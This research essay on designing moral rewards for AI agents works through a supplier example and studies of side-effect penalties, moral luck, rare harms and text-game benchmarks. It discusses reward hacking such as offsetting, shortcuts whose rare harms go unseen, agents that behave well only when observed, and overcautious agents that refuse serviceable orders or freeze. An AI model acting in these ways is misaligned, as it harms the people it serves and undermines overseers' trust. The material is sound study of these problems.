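The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the episode began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with simple agents in grid worlds. In one world, an agent had to reach a goal while a belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a change from the starting state. Under two of the three measures of change they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. The penalty for change caused this behaviour, since an agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

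Another option is to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This solved the sushi problem but caused a new one. In another simulated environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They prevented it by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

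A score that counts only losses to people wouldn't encourage offsetting, since rescuing a vase makes nobody worse off. But another of their examples would still be a problem. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so an agent judged against doing nothing wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but say that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

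For the supplier, the equivalent of following the road is meeting its obligations by shipping what it promised on time and obeying the firm's rules. In their philosophical work on harm, Beckers and colleagues similarly compare a person's welfare with a default level, which can depend on what the person is entitled to expect. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, he hasn't harmed Robin. But if Robin is his caddy and has received a new set every season, Batman plausibly has harmed him. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the choice, because this shows what their disagreement is about.

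### The supplier's score under each baseline

Suppose the clinic's machine is already out of order on Monday. Shipping the part to the clinic earns the firm 300, and selling it to the second buyer earns 500. Without the part, the clinic loses 400 from missed appointments, and breaking the promise carries a separate penalty of 200. The score is the firm's earnings minus the clinic's loss and any penalty.

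| Baseline | Ship to the clinic | Sell to the second buyer | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 300 | 300 | −200 |
| Agent does nothing | 300 | 300 | −200 |
| Agent meets its obligations | 300 | −100 | −600 |

If the baseline is what would have happened had the promise been kept, the clinic loses a working machine, and the sale scores 500 − 400 − 200 = −100. If the baseline is Monday, the clinic loses nothing, because its machine was already idle, and the sale scores 500 − 200 = 300. Keeping the promise also scores 300, so training doesn't favor either choice. Giving the clinic's welfare more weight doesn't help, because its measured loss is zero.

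The starting-state and inaction baselines give the same scores here only because the machine was already broken. If it were running on Monday and due to fail on Friday without the new part, the starting-state baseline would count the loss of 400 and the sale would score −100. The inaction baseline would still count no loss, because the machine would also have failed if the agent had done nothing.

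Counting gains as well as losses would break the tie. With the starting state as baseline, shipping to the clinic would then score 700, and the sale would score 300 plus the second buyer's gain. If that gain exceeded 400, the sale would score higher. People who think the clinic has a special claim on the part will not want another customer's gain to outweigh that claim.

If the agent has promised one part to two clinics, it cannot meet all its obligations, so the designer has to say which promise the agent keeps in the obligations baseline. The baseline also depends on a complete list of duties. If nobody lists the duty to warn customers about a faulty part, the agent stays silent in the baseline too, and its silence in the real episode looks harmless.

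### When the damage would have happened anyway

A program can compute the baseline by running the same week again with the agent following a different policy. This is an advantage of training in simulation, but comparing outcomes with the baseline misses some harms. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died without the bombing too, so the comparison shows no harm.

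Beckers and colleagues deal with this by defining harm in terms of what caused the outcome. An action harms someone if it leaves them below the default level and if that action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation allows other facts to be held fixed as they actually were. The rebels never killed anyone in the camp, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have survived if the drone had not attacked. The test is computationally hard in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because models of harm will have few variables, but a model of a simulated firm with thousands of log entries might have many.

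The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model has only two options, swerving into the fence or hitting the vehicle, so swerving prevented something worse. Bob believes he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. Adding that third option strengthens his complaint if he is right.

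They also criticise using a default action as the baseline. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, this method compares the doctor's action with itself and finds no harm, although the patient is plainly worse off. Similarly, when the program computes the obligations baseline by rerunning the week with an agent that keeps its word, it finds no harm if the original agent did everything it was supposed to do. That may be acceptable for training, which is meant to change conduct, but it makes the score a poor record of what people suffered.

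### A promise as an entry in the log

Computer scientists have long worked on ways to record promises so that a program can detect broken ones. In *Cupid*, Chopra and Singh (2015) write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that x commits to y that if r happens, u will happen too. The supplier's promise needs a little more detail than this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The supplier |
| Creditor | The clinic |
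| Content | Delivery of one part, identified by order number |
| Condition | None |
| Deadline | Friday, 5 p.m. |
| Release | The clinic agrees to cancel or change the order |

From such a record and a database of events, the program can compute the state of the promise:

$$\text{violated} = \text{created} \wedge \text{condition met} \wedge \text{not fulfilled by the deadline}$$

*Tosca* (2017) gives a short example in Cupid. A merchant quotes a price, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant must ship within five units of payment. If the customer pays at time 8 and nothing has shipped by time 13, the merchant has broken the commitment. If the customer never pays, the commitment expires and the merchant has done nothing wrong. *Hercule* (2021), a language for contracts, derives the violated state automatically once someone specifies which events trigger a commitment and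 which fulfil it.

Leaving out a field or wording the content carelessly can change what a promise requires. According to *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline. An agent that promised delivery "soon" could therefore never be recorded as breaking its promise. Chopra and Singh show that a commitment to deliver "all items" once a customer pays some price would oblige the merchant to hand over everything in the shop, while a commitment to deliver "some item" would let it send any item. They solve this with identifiers that tie each delivery to a particular order.

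Release conditions matter because circumstances change and people renegotiate. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment records to coordinate language-model agents that delegate work to one another. Changes to the terms take effect only after both sides agree. When an agent finishes a task, it submits evidence, and the agent that requested the work checks that evidence before closing the record. Nguyen and colleagues don't train agents with these records, but the same safeguards would suit a reward. The supplier's apology wouldn't release it from its promise, but the clinic could move the deadline by agreeing to wait until Monday. The supplier also couldn't close the record just by saying it had delivered the part.

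A record can also include compensation. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant that fails to ship commits to refunding 110% of the payment. The log then shows whether a merchant that broke its promise also made amends, so a designer can penalise the two cases differently.

Promises usually appear as sentences in emails, so they have to be converted into records. The designer can give the agent a special action for making promises, which makes them easy to record but is artificial. Alternatively, a language model can read the emails and fill in the fields. This means relying on a judge again, but for a much narrower question than how ethical the agent seems. Some cases will still be difficult, because some customers might read "We'll do our best to get it to you by Friday" as a promise and others as a polite refusal.

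### A rule as a test on a state and an action

Rules are often simpler to check, because many apply at the moment of action. Such a rule can be written as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For the supplier, the function could return 1 if the agent ships an item reserved for someone other than the recipient. The state must record the reservation, and the function must account for any exceptions, such as medical emergencies.

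A promise is owed to someone, the creditor, who can waive it. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring* raises the question of who the creditor would be for the ban on running a red light, but doesn't answer it. There may be nobody whose consent would excuse the driver, so a field for recording a release makes little sense for a rule like that.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice some people to save others. Each norm specifies a type of conduct or outcome, whether it is required or forbidden, a measure of how far the agent's policy shows it, and the norm's rank. The environment reports morally relevant events at every step, and separate code turns them into a score, so a designer can rescore the same episode under different moral priorities without rerunning it.

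### How should the terms be combined?

The program now has several numbers, for earnings, harm, breaches and violations, but training needs one. A weighted sum is the usual answer. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty d, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward r for the task:

$$r - \beta\, d$$

They prefer this to an outright ban because some disruption is necessary. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it should do so if the omelette is worth enough, but it shouldn't smash a vase just to save a few steps. The same flexibility lets the supplier's agent break its promise for a high enough offer. With the obligations baseline, that means any offer that earns the firm more than 900.

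Sums can also go wrong when each penalty looks sensible by itself. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 rate events on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −10 to killing a person and −3 to breaking a vase. The agent could reach its goal only by a path that killed one person or a path that broke ten vases. The vases added up to −30, so the totals favoured killing the person. But when Wang asked the same model to compare the two paths as a whole, it preferred breaking the vases. Wang then added small rewards for episodes that the model preferred, and by the end of training the agent avoided the person. The model's ratings of single events mostly agreed with those of 15 people, so checking the penalties one at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem.

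A hard constraint takes some conduct off the market altogether. In the standard form that Rosen and colleagues describe, the agent maximises its expected reward, J_R, while keeping the expected cost of each kind of violation, J_C, below a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

If the limit on broken promises is zero, the agent won't sell the part it promised to the clinic to anyone else, whatever they offer. It will also refuse an emergency ward that needs the part for a patient already on the table, and if it has promised one part to two clinics, no policy satisfies the constraint. A limit above zero avoids these problems, but it applies to the average over many episodes, so an agent allowed to break one promise in twenty can save its breaches for the most profitable sales.

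Strict ranking is a compromise in which a lower-ranked consideration matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. Rosen and colleagues approximate it with very unequal weights. In one of their environments, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch diverts it so that it kills three, and pushing a bystander in front of it kills only the bystander. One norm forbids causing harm by pushing, and another calls for fewer deaths. The higher-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. Their formula gives these scores:

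| Option | Deaths | Score if avoiding pushing ranks first | Score if reducing deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the ranks changes the best option from flipping the switch to pushing the bystander. The weights also grow quickly with the number of norms. By the same formula, the top norm's weight is 20,200 with three norms and about two million with four. At that point, differences in the lowest norm are so small that an agent would probably have trouble learning from them. The ranking also isn't perfectly strict, because saving enough lives can still outweigh an increase of less than half a percentage point in the chance of pushing.

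### Agents that score well by doing nothing

If harm means a loss compared with inaction, an agent that does nothing never causes harm. In the trolley case, flipping the switch would count as harming the three people on the side track, but letting five people die would not count as harming anyone. Some philosophers would defend this distinction between doing harm and allowing it, but a designer who picks the inaction baseline for convenience adopts it without argument.

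Rewarding the task gives the agent a reason to act, as long as the penalties aren't too heavy. If β is large enough in the formula of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty for almost any departure from inaction is greater than the reward for the task. Hard constraints can also keep an agent from acting. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot is likely to break one of its laws whichever way it moves, so it stays still and leaves its human colleagues in danger.

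The obligations baseline catches this better because it treats a failure to act as a possible cause of harm. Beckers and colleagues also allow that someone who promised to water a neighbour's plants can harm the neighbour by not watering them. In the supplier example, making the promise and then doing nothing scores −600, the worst result in the table.

But an agent can also avoid making promises. If it turns the clinic away on Monday, it owes nothing and scores 0. Suppose it thinks that it will manage to deliver with probability p, earning 300, and otherwise ends up with −600. Promising is then worthwhile only if

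$$300p - 600(1-p) > 0$$

which means that p has to be above two thirds. Doubling the penalties for harm and breach raises the threshold to 80%. A designer who keeps increasing penalties to make the agent more trustworthy may end up with one that turns away clinics it could probably have served. Adding a duty to accept reasonable orders would help, although someone would then have to define a reasonable order.

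### Who decides what a broken promise costs?

The supplier's log gives no basis for setting the penalty for a broken promise at 200. Rigley and colleagues object that programmers usually set such numbers by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves as they want. They ask why the penalty for delaying a medical delivery by one minute should be 10 points and not 50. In the research on self-driving cars that they cite, the penalty for a collision ranges from 10 to 1,000. They also cite experiments in which experts needed an average of four attempts to design a working reward for a grid of only 16 squares. The choice of numbers matters morally, but the programmer making it may know little about ethics or medicine.

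One reply is to rely on ethical theory. A theory can settle the structure of the reward, such as whether a breach counts when nobody suffers or whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. It is much less likely to supply the number 200. Rigley and colleagues therefore take their numbers from models that specialists already use. For the defibrillator drone, they estimate the patient's chance of survival after t minutes as

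$$0.549\,t^{-0.584}$$

By this formula, increasing the delay from one minute to two lowers the chance of survival by about 18 percentage points, while increasing it from ten minutes to eleven lowers it by less than one point. A fixed penalty per minute would not reflect that difference.

Rigley and colleagues compared rewards based on specialist models with hand-set ones in three kinds of task, each with five grids and five hand-set versions per grid. In the game reserve, the model-based drone never disturbed any wildlife, while the hand-set versions often did. In the defibrillator task, the model-based version did better than the average hand-set version but only equalled the best. In the disaster-relief task, some hand-set versions beat it. This is decent evidence that specialist models make rewards more consistent, but the tests favoured the model-based rewards. One programmer wrote all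 the hand-set rewards, and in the disaster-relief and defibrillator tasks, the formula that supplied the model-based reward also measured success. The model-based rewards also still involved some moral choices, such as the assumption in the disaster-relief task that deaths, people affected and financial damage were equally important.

Another approach is to ask the people affected. Clinics know better than programmers how much a late part harms them, and a contract that specifies compensation already contains a figure both sides have accepted. The agent may then treat that figure as a fee for breaking promises, which some clinics would accept and others would resent. Tennant and colleagues point out that people often disagree about which rules should take priority, and they treat the question of whose values an AI system should follow as outside their paper's scope. A survey can reveal that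 disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to handle it.

A designer can also try several reward functions and see whether the answer changes. Let w be the weight on the clinic's loss and B the penalty for a breach. With the obligations baseline, keeping the promise scores higher whenever

$$400w + B > 200$$

If the breach penalty B is 200, any positive weight w on the clinic's loss is enough. Without a separate breach penalty, w has to be more than 0.5. People with different views about promises could therefore agree on what the agent should do here, and the exact penalty matters less than the objection suggests. But if the baseline is the starting state, w drops out and the result depends only on whether B is above 200. Testing several rewards is useful partly because it reveals cases like this, where one person's choice of number determines the result.

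### Harms that are hard to count

Some harms are not obvious from a log. Suppose the supplier's agent replies to a complaint from the clinic's manager by copying in her whole department and listing her past mistakes. The part arrives on time and no patient suffers, but the reply humiliates her. Tennant and colleagues note that harm means such different things in different settings that a general definition is not yet possible, and that explicit rules can miss preferences people find hard to put into words.

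In Wang's study, GPT-3.5 rated changing clothes as acceptable in private and inappropriate in public, so a program would need to know where the agent was. Its rating for eating in public differed from people's, apparently because it was based on eating in a restaurant, while some of the 15 people imagined public transport. The manager's humiliation depends on even more context, including who read the email, what they already knew and whether the agent's list was accurate.

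Lost trust is somewhat easier to measure, because it tends to change what people do. A simulated clinic that no longer trusts the supplier might order elsewhere, ask for payment guarantees or check every delivery. A program can count these actions over a long enough episode, but it would miss a clinic that has lost trust and has nowhere else to buy. The designer would also have to write or train a simulated customer that loses trust the way real customers do.

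To measure humiliation, the designer could ask the simulated manager how she feels or have a judge read the email. Either method reintroduces ratings of text and their biases, but may still be better than leaving humiliation out, which gives it a weight of zero. A cautious designer could use the rating only to subtract points, so that a rude email lowers the score but politeness can't offset the harm from a part that never arrived.

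## Does scoring outcomes reward luck instead of good choices?

An agent controls only part of what ends up in the event log. Suppose two copies of the supplier's agent skip the test that would show whether the clinic's part works, because testing takes an hour. One copy's part works, and the firm earns its 300. The other's fails on Friday, the clinic loses 400 from missed appointments, and the score is −100. Both copies made the same choice with the same information, but the first gets a much better score.

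### Moral luck and failed attempts

Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes, although he was just as negligent. Nagel was replying to a paper by Bernard Williams, and their two papers made the problem of moral luck famous. The principle at stake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, is that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control.

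Failed attempts raise the same problem. Nagel observes that attempted murder carries a lighter penalty than murder, even if the only difference is that a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Scoring effects from an event log can remove the penalty entirely. If the supplier's agent tries to sell the clinic's part but the warehouse software rejects the order, the clinic gets its delivery, and the agent's score is the same as if it had never tried.

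Philosophers disagree about whether results should affect blame. Nagel thinks our judgments do depend on results. In his example, someone who left a baby in a running bath knows, before finding out what happened, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned but have only been careless if it hasn't. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Zimmerman replies that a person whose harmful plan succeeds is responsible for more things but is not more blameworthy. Developers don't have to settle this, because training is meant to change what an agent does next rather than to assign blame. But they do need a standard for which choices to encourage.

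### Which consequences make a choice right?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism uses four people to compare several standards for judging acts. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak crash. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he wasn't paying attention. Carol notices the rot and serves the meat anyway, hoping nobody will get sick. Don, Bob and Carol's son, gives the meat to his sister without knowing that rotten meat is dangerous. All the children who eat it get sick.

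| Consequences that count | Alice | Bob | Carol | Don |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Objectively likely | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Foreseeable by that person | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Foreseen | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Intended | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Some utilitarians accept the first row and say that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame. Others judge a choice by its expected consequences, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor choosing between two procedures. One always causes 10 minutes of pain. The other causes 20 minutes with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so it causes 2 minutes on average. The second is the better choice,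 even when it causes 20 minutes of pain.

### Why ordinary luck averages out

The score for a single episode follows the first row of the table, but reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using many episodes. If an agent chooses the riskier procedure 1,000 times, about 100 patients suffer for 20 minutes and the other 900 feel nothing. The 100 bad episodes make the policy less likely to choose that procedure, but the 900 good ones more than offset this, because the average score is −2, compared with −10 for the alternative. The policy therefore moves towards the choice with the better expected outcome.

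Alice's choice also scores well on average, because nearly all bus journeys end safely. An agent in Bob's position learns to look at the meat if it can, because episodes in which it looks go better. If Don has no way to tell rotten meat from fresh, the penalty can only teach him to serve less meat. Training on average reward therefore encourages the choices that are best given what the agent could have found out and the probabilities built into the simulator.

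A defence of punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts has the same structure. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis imagines sentencing anyone who attempts murder to draw straws, with a risk of death equal to the risk they imposed on the victim. The court could instead re-enact the crime and see whether the stand-in victim dies, or use the original crime as the draw, which is what existing practice does. Everyone who imposes the same risk then faces the same risk of punishment. Lewis suspects that this is still unjust but can't say why. A criminal usually faces one draw, whereas a policy in training faces thousands, so its average penalty comes close to the risk it imposes. Training therefore also discourages attempts that fail, provided that similar attempts sometimes succeed.

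Forecasting experiments support the claim that models can learn probabilities from single chance events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about news events, rewarding each forecast by what then happened. The model never saw a true probability. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score, which measures squared error, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Training also halved the gap between its stated confidence and how often events occurred. The researchers work for the company that built the system, and forecasting the news is not a moral task, but the result concerns the same mechanism of learning from single outcomes.

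The training algorithm matters, however. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a small model to predict the results of gene experiments using several common algorithms. Most produced good probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.04 or less, but standard group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made the model far too confident, with an error of 0.29. GRPO scores each of several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. When an unlikely event happens, a confident model's rewards are widely spread, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Without the division, GRPO did as well as the others. Turtel and colleagues also left it out and subtracted only the average.

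Dividing by the spread can also hide how severe a rare harm is. Suppose an algorithm compares eight episodes, four that use a shortcut and earn 1 and four that earn 0. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the spread, each shortcut episode scores +1. If one shortcut causes a disaster, that episode scores about −2.6, whether the disaster subtracts 500 or 50,000 from the reward. If this happens once in 10,000 uses, the penalty can't offset thousands of positive scores, so the policy would learn to take the shortcut however long training continued.

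### When the harm never appears in training

Even an algorithm that faithfully maximises average reward needs to see the harm. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 each time and causes a harm of 50,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. Its expected value is

$$1 - \frac{50{,}000}{10{,}000} = -4$$

so a well-informed agent would never take it. But the probability that 1,000 uses pass without any harm is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

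In about 90% of training runs of that size, the shortcut scores 1 every time, so training rewards it. If the harm occurs once, the average score is −49, which makes the shortcut look about twelve times as bad as it is. These errors average out across many training runs, but a developer usually has only one. The developer would need about 30,000 uses of the shortcut to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. After deployment, a system that took the shortcut a million times a day would cause the harm about 100 times a day.

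The forecasting results don't help much here. Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so their model couldn't have output a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 even if it had learned to estimate one.

Misconduct can also be rare because the agent seldom attempts it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge which answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. The last of such behaviour is hard to remove by training, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Standard methods directly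 lower the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, so as the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs to learn from.

Averaging scores across episodes doesn't discourage attempts that can never succeed in the simulation. If the simulated warehouse software always blocks the sale of reserved stock, the AI system never loses points for trying to sell it, but the software at a real firm may be less reliable. A designer can apply the rule to the attempt itself and subtract points whether or not the order goes through. Similarly, the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences.

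### Making rare harms count

A designer who controls the simulator can make disasters happen more often and correct the score. *FIRE* (2022) does this for computer networks, in which failures are rare but costly. It simulates failures at a raised probability and multiplies each result by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one. If the shortcut's harm occurs in 1 use in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, episodes with the harm get a weight of 0.001 and the others a weight of 1.111. The expected value stays the same:

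$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times (1 - 50{,}000) + 0.9 \times 1.111 \times 1 \approx -4$$

At the raised rate, the harm has a more than 99% chance of occurring at least once in 50 uses. Without the correction, the harm from the shortcut would appear to be about 5,000 per use, and an agent trained on that figure might refuse useful actions that carry tiny risks.

The correction requires the true probability. If the designer wrongly believes that the harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, the corrected value of the shortcut is +0.5, and training will efficiently teach the system to take it. Someone also has to think of the harm before the simulator can produce it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that some simulators can generate events without providing their probabilities.

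When the rare event is the agent's own conduct, the policy's probabilities can correct for sampling that conduct more often than it occurs. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This let them estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method works only if the altered model can produce every kind of harm the original can, and it still needs a judge to decide what counts as harm.

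Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea in training. A second model learned to find low-reward outputs, and training then lowered their probability in the main model. In a toy test, a small model completed the words "This man is a" with up to two more tokens, and the researchers calculated the total probability of offensive completions. Standard training reduced this probability quickly and then made little progress. The new method reduced it much further with almost no loss of average reward. However, each update took about twice as much computation, and completing a sentence with two tokens is a much simpler task than running a business for a week.

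Another approach is to save the environment at the moment of decision and simulate several futures from there. If the supplier's agent has just chosen a cheap courier, the program can simulate the delivery 50 times and score the choice by the average outcome. The program can also run both options under the same traffic and weather, so that the effects of shared chance events cancel out when it compares them. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a method that uses this cancellation in an artificial task, where an agent chose between a path that rewarded its last action and a path that gave rewards by coin toss. With heavy random noise added to the rewards, the method beat all the alternatives.

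Branching removes a lot of ordinary luck, but 1,000 branches still miss a 1-in-10,000 harm about 90% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift sampling towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in a rare failure. Doing the same for simulated futures requires a way to recognise that a situation is becoming dangerous. Branching also depends on the simulator getting later events right, and any flaw in the simulator will appear in every branch.

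A designer can instead penalize risk when the agent takes it. If 5% of untested parts fail and each failure costs the clinic 400, the penalty for skipping the test is 20 every time. Both copies of the agent from the opening example then get the same penalty, and the designer doesn't have to wait for a part to fail. But the 5% is hard to know, especially for a shortcut that the designer hasn't anticipated. Lewis also points out that "amount of risk" could mean the objective chance, what a well-equipped observer should believe, what someone with the offender's information should believe, or what the offender did believe. If the simulator uses explicit probabilities, a program can read the objective chance from its own settings, but what the offender did believe depends on the agent's state of mind.

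### Can an outcome reward detect intention?

Bob and Carol serve the same meat to the same children, so their event logs may be identical, even though Carol knew the meat was rotten. Similarly, one agent might deliver the clinic's part because it promised to, and another because it expects someone to check. Better sampling won't distinguish these agents if they act alike in every episode.

Training may even strengthen the worse motive, since the reward reinforces the agent's reasoning along with its actions. An agent that delivers the part because the clinic would notice if it were missing becomes more likely to reason that way again.

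Varying the episodes can partly distinguish an agent's motives. In a week when nobody would notice a missing part, an agent that cares only about not being caught may sell it, and the log will record a broken promise. This resembles a view in the moral luck debate that we should judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances. But the designer has to create situations in which different motives lead to different actions, and the reward still can't distinguish motives that do so only outside training.

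Knowing the result can distort human raters' judgment, even though they may seem better placed to judge intention. In studies by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who compared two agents differing only in outcome tended to find them equally blameworthy. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they judged the agent more negligent. Raters who learn how an episode ended, as in the shopping experiments with hindsight, might likewise judge an unlucky agent more negligent than it was. Showing them a lucky and an unlucky episode side by side would probably reduce this error.

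### Rewarding steps or results

Rewarding individual steps can remove much of the luck in outcome scores. A program can check whether the agent tested the part, looked up the reservation or asked the clinic before changing the date, without judging its motives. Step rewards also show more clearly than a single score at the end of the week which action led to the penalty.

But rewarding steps works only if the designer already knows which steps matter. An agent rewarded for testing parts can test every one and still ship the faulty ones. Rewarding outcomes catches this if failures are common enough to appear in training, and it lets the agent discover a better procedure than the designer's. It seems sensible to use both, penalising steps known to be dangerous and scoring the rest by outcome. Nagel also allows that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result can justify them, which is a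 reason to penalise those steps even when the outcome is good.

Scoring an agent's intentions requires a judge to assess its stated reasons, so it has the same weaknesses as rewarding moral reasoning by judging text. Turtel and colleagues argue that a model judging a forecast re-reads the information the forecaster had, whereas the event itself adds new evidence. No later event settles what an agent intended in the same way, although its conduct in other episodes provides some evidence.

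## What happened when agents were trained on moral rewards in games?

Researchers have mostly tried moral rewards in games, where the game's program already tracks every move. These rewards clearly change what agents do, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has learned to care about an outcome or only to repeat a move that used to score well.

### An artificial conscience for text adventures

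The 25 Jiminy Cricket games are text adventures that the company Infocom wrote in the 1980s. A player types short commands and reads what happens. To annotate the games, a team of students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked each morally significant event as good or bad, noted whether it affected the agent or others, and rated its degree from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2, and a failed attempt at theft 1.

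The games' scoring was a poor moral guide. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert solutions to the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard.

They tried to correct this with an "artificial conscience". The underlying agent uses a small language model to suggest commands and a second network to estimate how many points each command will eventually bring, written Q. The conscience is another language model, trained to classify short descriptions of conduct as right or wrong. It reads each suggested command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it sounds. If the score passes a threshold τ, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value:

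$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{immoral}}(a) > \tau\right]$$

Here c is the situation, a is the command, and the last term is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Ten is so large on this scale that subtracting it effectively bans the command.

The classifier's score depends on a but not on c, so a command to take a lamp would get the same score whether the lamp belonged to the player or to a neighbour. The annotations do depend on the situation, but Hendrycks and colleagues intended them only for evaluation, so the main experiment used the classifier's score to steer the agent. For comparison, the researchers also used the annotations to steer it, and they tried subtracting 0.5 from the training reward for each immoral action instead of lowering the command's value.

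| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier lowers the command's value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotations lower the command's value | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Classifier lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The immorality score adds up the severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. The classifier reduced it by 39% with almost no loss of progress in the games. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table. When the annotations replaced the classifier, immorality almost disappeared, so most of the misconduct that remained with the classifier came from its mistakes. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions.

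The last row is the closest to training on an event log, since the game's own record of conduct changed the reward. Immorality fell by 60%, more than with the classifier but much less than with a ban based on the same annotations. A penalty of 0.5 may have been too small to outweigh the points on offer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a reward has a basic advantage over a ban because it can take account of what an action led to.

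These agents completed less than 4% of a game on average, so they probably faced few of the harder choices.

### Steering trained agents at the moment of choice

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to agents that were already trained. They tested their method on ten of the 134 text-based games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which contains more than 572,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent picks from a list of actions, and annotations record three kinds of misconduct.

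Power is the agent's ability to influence the state of the world. The benchmark adds up four sources of power over a game: physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence. Ethical violations are scenarios in which the agent broke a rule, such as one against stealing or deception. Disutility is the number of scenarios in which the agent's action made other characters worse off, so a small injury counts as much as a massacre.

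The benchmark also has a label for promises, but Mujtaba and colleagues studied only the ten most common of its thirteen kinds of violation, which did not include promises. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about promise-keeping.

The researchers trained one agent for each game to earn as many points as possible. They also trained classifiers, on other games, to predict whether an action involved a given kind of misconduct. When the agent had to choose, it drew its action from a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

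$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{points}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{moral}}(a)$$

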